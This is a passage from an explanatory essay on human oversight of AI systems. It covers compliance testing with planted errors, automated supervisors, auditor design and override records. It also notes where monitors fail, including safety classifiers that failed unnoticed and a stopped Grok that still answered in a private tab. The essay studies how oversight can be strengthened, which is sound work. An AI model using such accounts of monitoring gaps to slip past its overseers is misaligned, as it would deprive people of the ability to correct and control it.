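Another reply to Green is that even a poor check stops some errors. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what would have happened without the AI. In the earlier example, a hospital group had 10,000 drafts a month with an error rate of 5%, and 333 faulty messages reached patients. If doctors writing unaided would have made serious errors in 2% of their replies, or 200, adopting the drafts added 133 faulty messages. If they would have made errors in 4%, or 400, it prevented 67.

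These rates are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. A weak check helps if the operator would use the AI anyway. But if managers or regulators accept the AI only because a person approves its output, the weak check may allow harm that would not otherwise occur. The error rate without AI is therefore essential evidence, and the simulation with 20 doctors did not measure it.

Laux, who devised the test of gates and switches with Baum, accepts much of Green's evidence and concentrates on who checks the overseers. Overseers fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so he wants institutions designed on the assumption that both problems will occur. His proposals include evidence that overseers can do the job, auditors who rotate so they don't depend on one client, group decisions, and ways to appeal. An outside panel that rereads the cases OpenAI declined to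 refer would follow the same approach.

The people doing the checking can also make mistakes. Groups can amplify an error as well as correct it, and Laux concedes that auditors lose experience when they are rotated. He also writes mainly about public institutions, while a private company can choose a friendly panel and ignore its advice. Still, an imperfect second check can be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the first. An outsider with no stake in a product launch is more likely than another manager on the same team to make different mistakes.

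Others would automate more of the supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the strain on accountability becomes acute when one or a few people are responsible for many AI agents, and proposes supplementing human supervisors with automated legal supervision. It cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who concludes that human monitoring alone is inadequate for capable agents. Part of the problem is that operators ask people to monitor systems that are supposed to perform better than people. The best evidence here for automation is Anthropic's test with coding agents, in which an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

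Automated supervisors can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did on its contractor platforms. They also apply categories that people gave them, so they can miss faults nobody foresaw. Because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, a provider of a high-risk system could use automation to support its overseers but not to replace them.

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose human review of only some medication instructions written by an LLM. Software compares each text with the prescription data and tests its readability. A person must review the text before release if the dose differs, a warning is missing or the text is too difficult for the patient. Other staff monitor how often texts need review and adjust the thresholds. They have built the pipeline but report no user study,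 so nobody knows how many dangerous instructions the software would miss.

In that design, people spend less time approving and more time deciding what deserves approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this position "over the loop", where people set objectives and review aggregate performance. It is probably the only workable position for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Random samples and planted errors matter more here, because people who no longer see individual outputs have few other ways to learn that the software has stopped working.

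### Why compliance is hard to test

Despite these disagreements, a regulator still has to decide whether a particular recruitment tool complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to find out. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers work with the system for a set time and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override.

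A small company could complete the checklist in an afternoon, but the doctors who approved faulty drafts could have passed every item on it. If a training certificate counts as proof of understanding, the provider has a reason to buy the certificate rather than find out what its overseers miss.

An experiment gives much better evidence but takes much more work. Suppose the seller of the ranking tool wants to show that recruiters catch at least 80% of faulty scores. It plants 100 errors, and recruiters catch 85. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%, so the test has not shown that they reach 80%. With 400 planted errors and 340 catches, the range narrows to about 81% to 88%, which is enough.

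If one score in 20 is faulty, which keeps the test realistic, recruiters must review 8,000 applications. At five minutes each, that takes 667 hours, or about four months of one person's full-time work. Making one score in five faulty cuts this to 167 hours, but recruiters would come to expect mistakes and so would probably do better in the test than at work. The calculation also treats every planted error as independent. If a few recruiters review them all, the seller needs to test more recruiters before it can conclude much about its customers' staff.

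Even a good test result may not last. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a provider should repeat the test after every update or change of staff, and they doubt that findings from one setting carry over to another. A recruiter with ten applications and plenty of time works under different conditions from one with 400 and a deadline.

Some requirements also lack a right answer to test against. For example, there are several definitions of a fair ranking, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Langer, Lazar and Baum fear that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its version was the best possible. The draft European standard on human oversight may narrow this freedom. But Sterz and colleagues point out that following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so the courts will eventually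 have to decide what "effective" means.

Better records might help. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to show the override but not what she saw, which version of the model she used or whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so software has to capture them then.

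Mototsugu Shiraki would add the clinician's own reasons to the record, including the alternatives she considered and what remained uncertain. He argues that software can confirm that a review took place but can't supply reasons that nobody wrote down. Recording reasons would make it easier to expose approvals given as a formality, but it could also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand, so an operator should also ask for reasons when reviewers accept an output, at least in a sample of cases.

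Structured documentation falls between a checklist and an experiment. Gaube and colleagues designed a template that records who monitors what, who may intervene and how warnings pass between teams. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding this on paper takes very little effort, but even a well-completed template doesn't show that either person would notice an unfair ranking.

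Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment when a checklist leaves the result unclear. It may be more practical to choose the method for each requirement. Finding out whether recruiters notice faulty scores takes an experiment with people. A stop button can be tested by pressing it and then trying every route into the product. At xAI in July 2025, such a test would have shown within minutes that Grok had stopped replying on X but was still answering users in its private tab.
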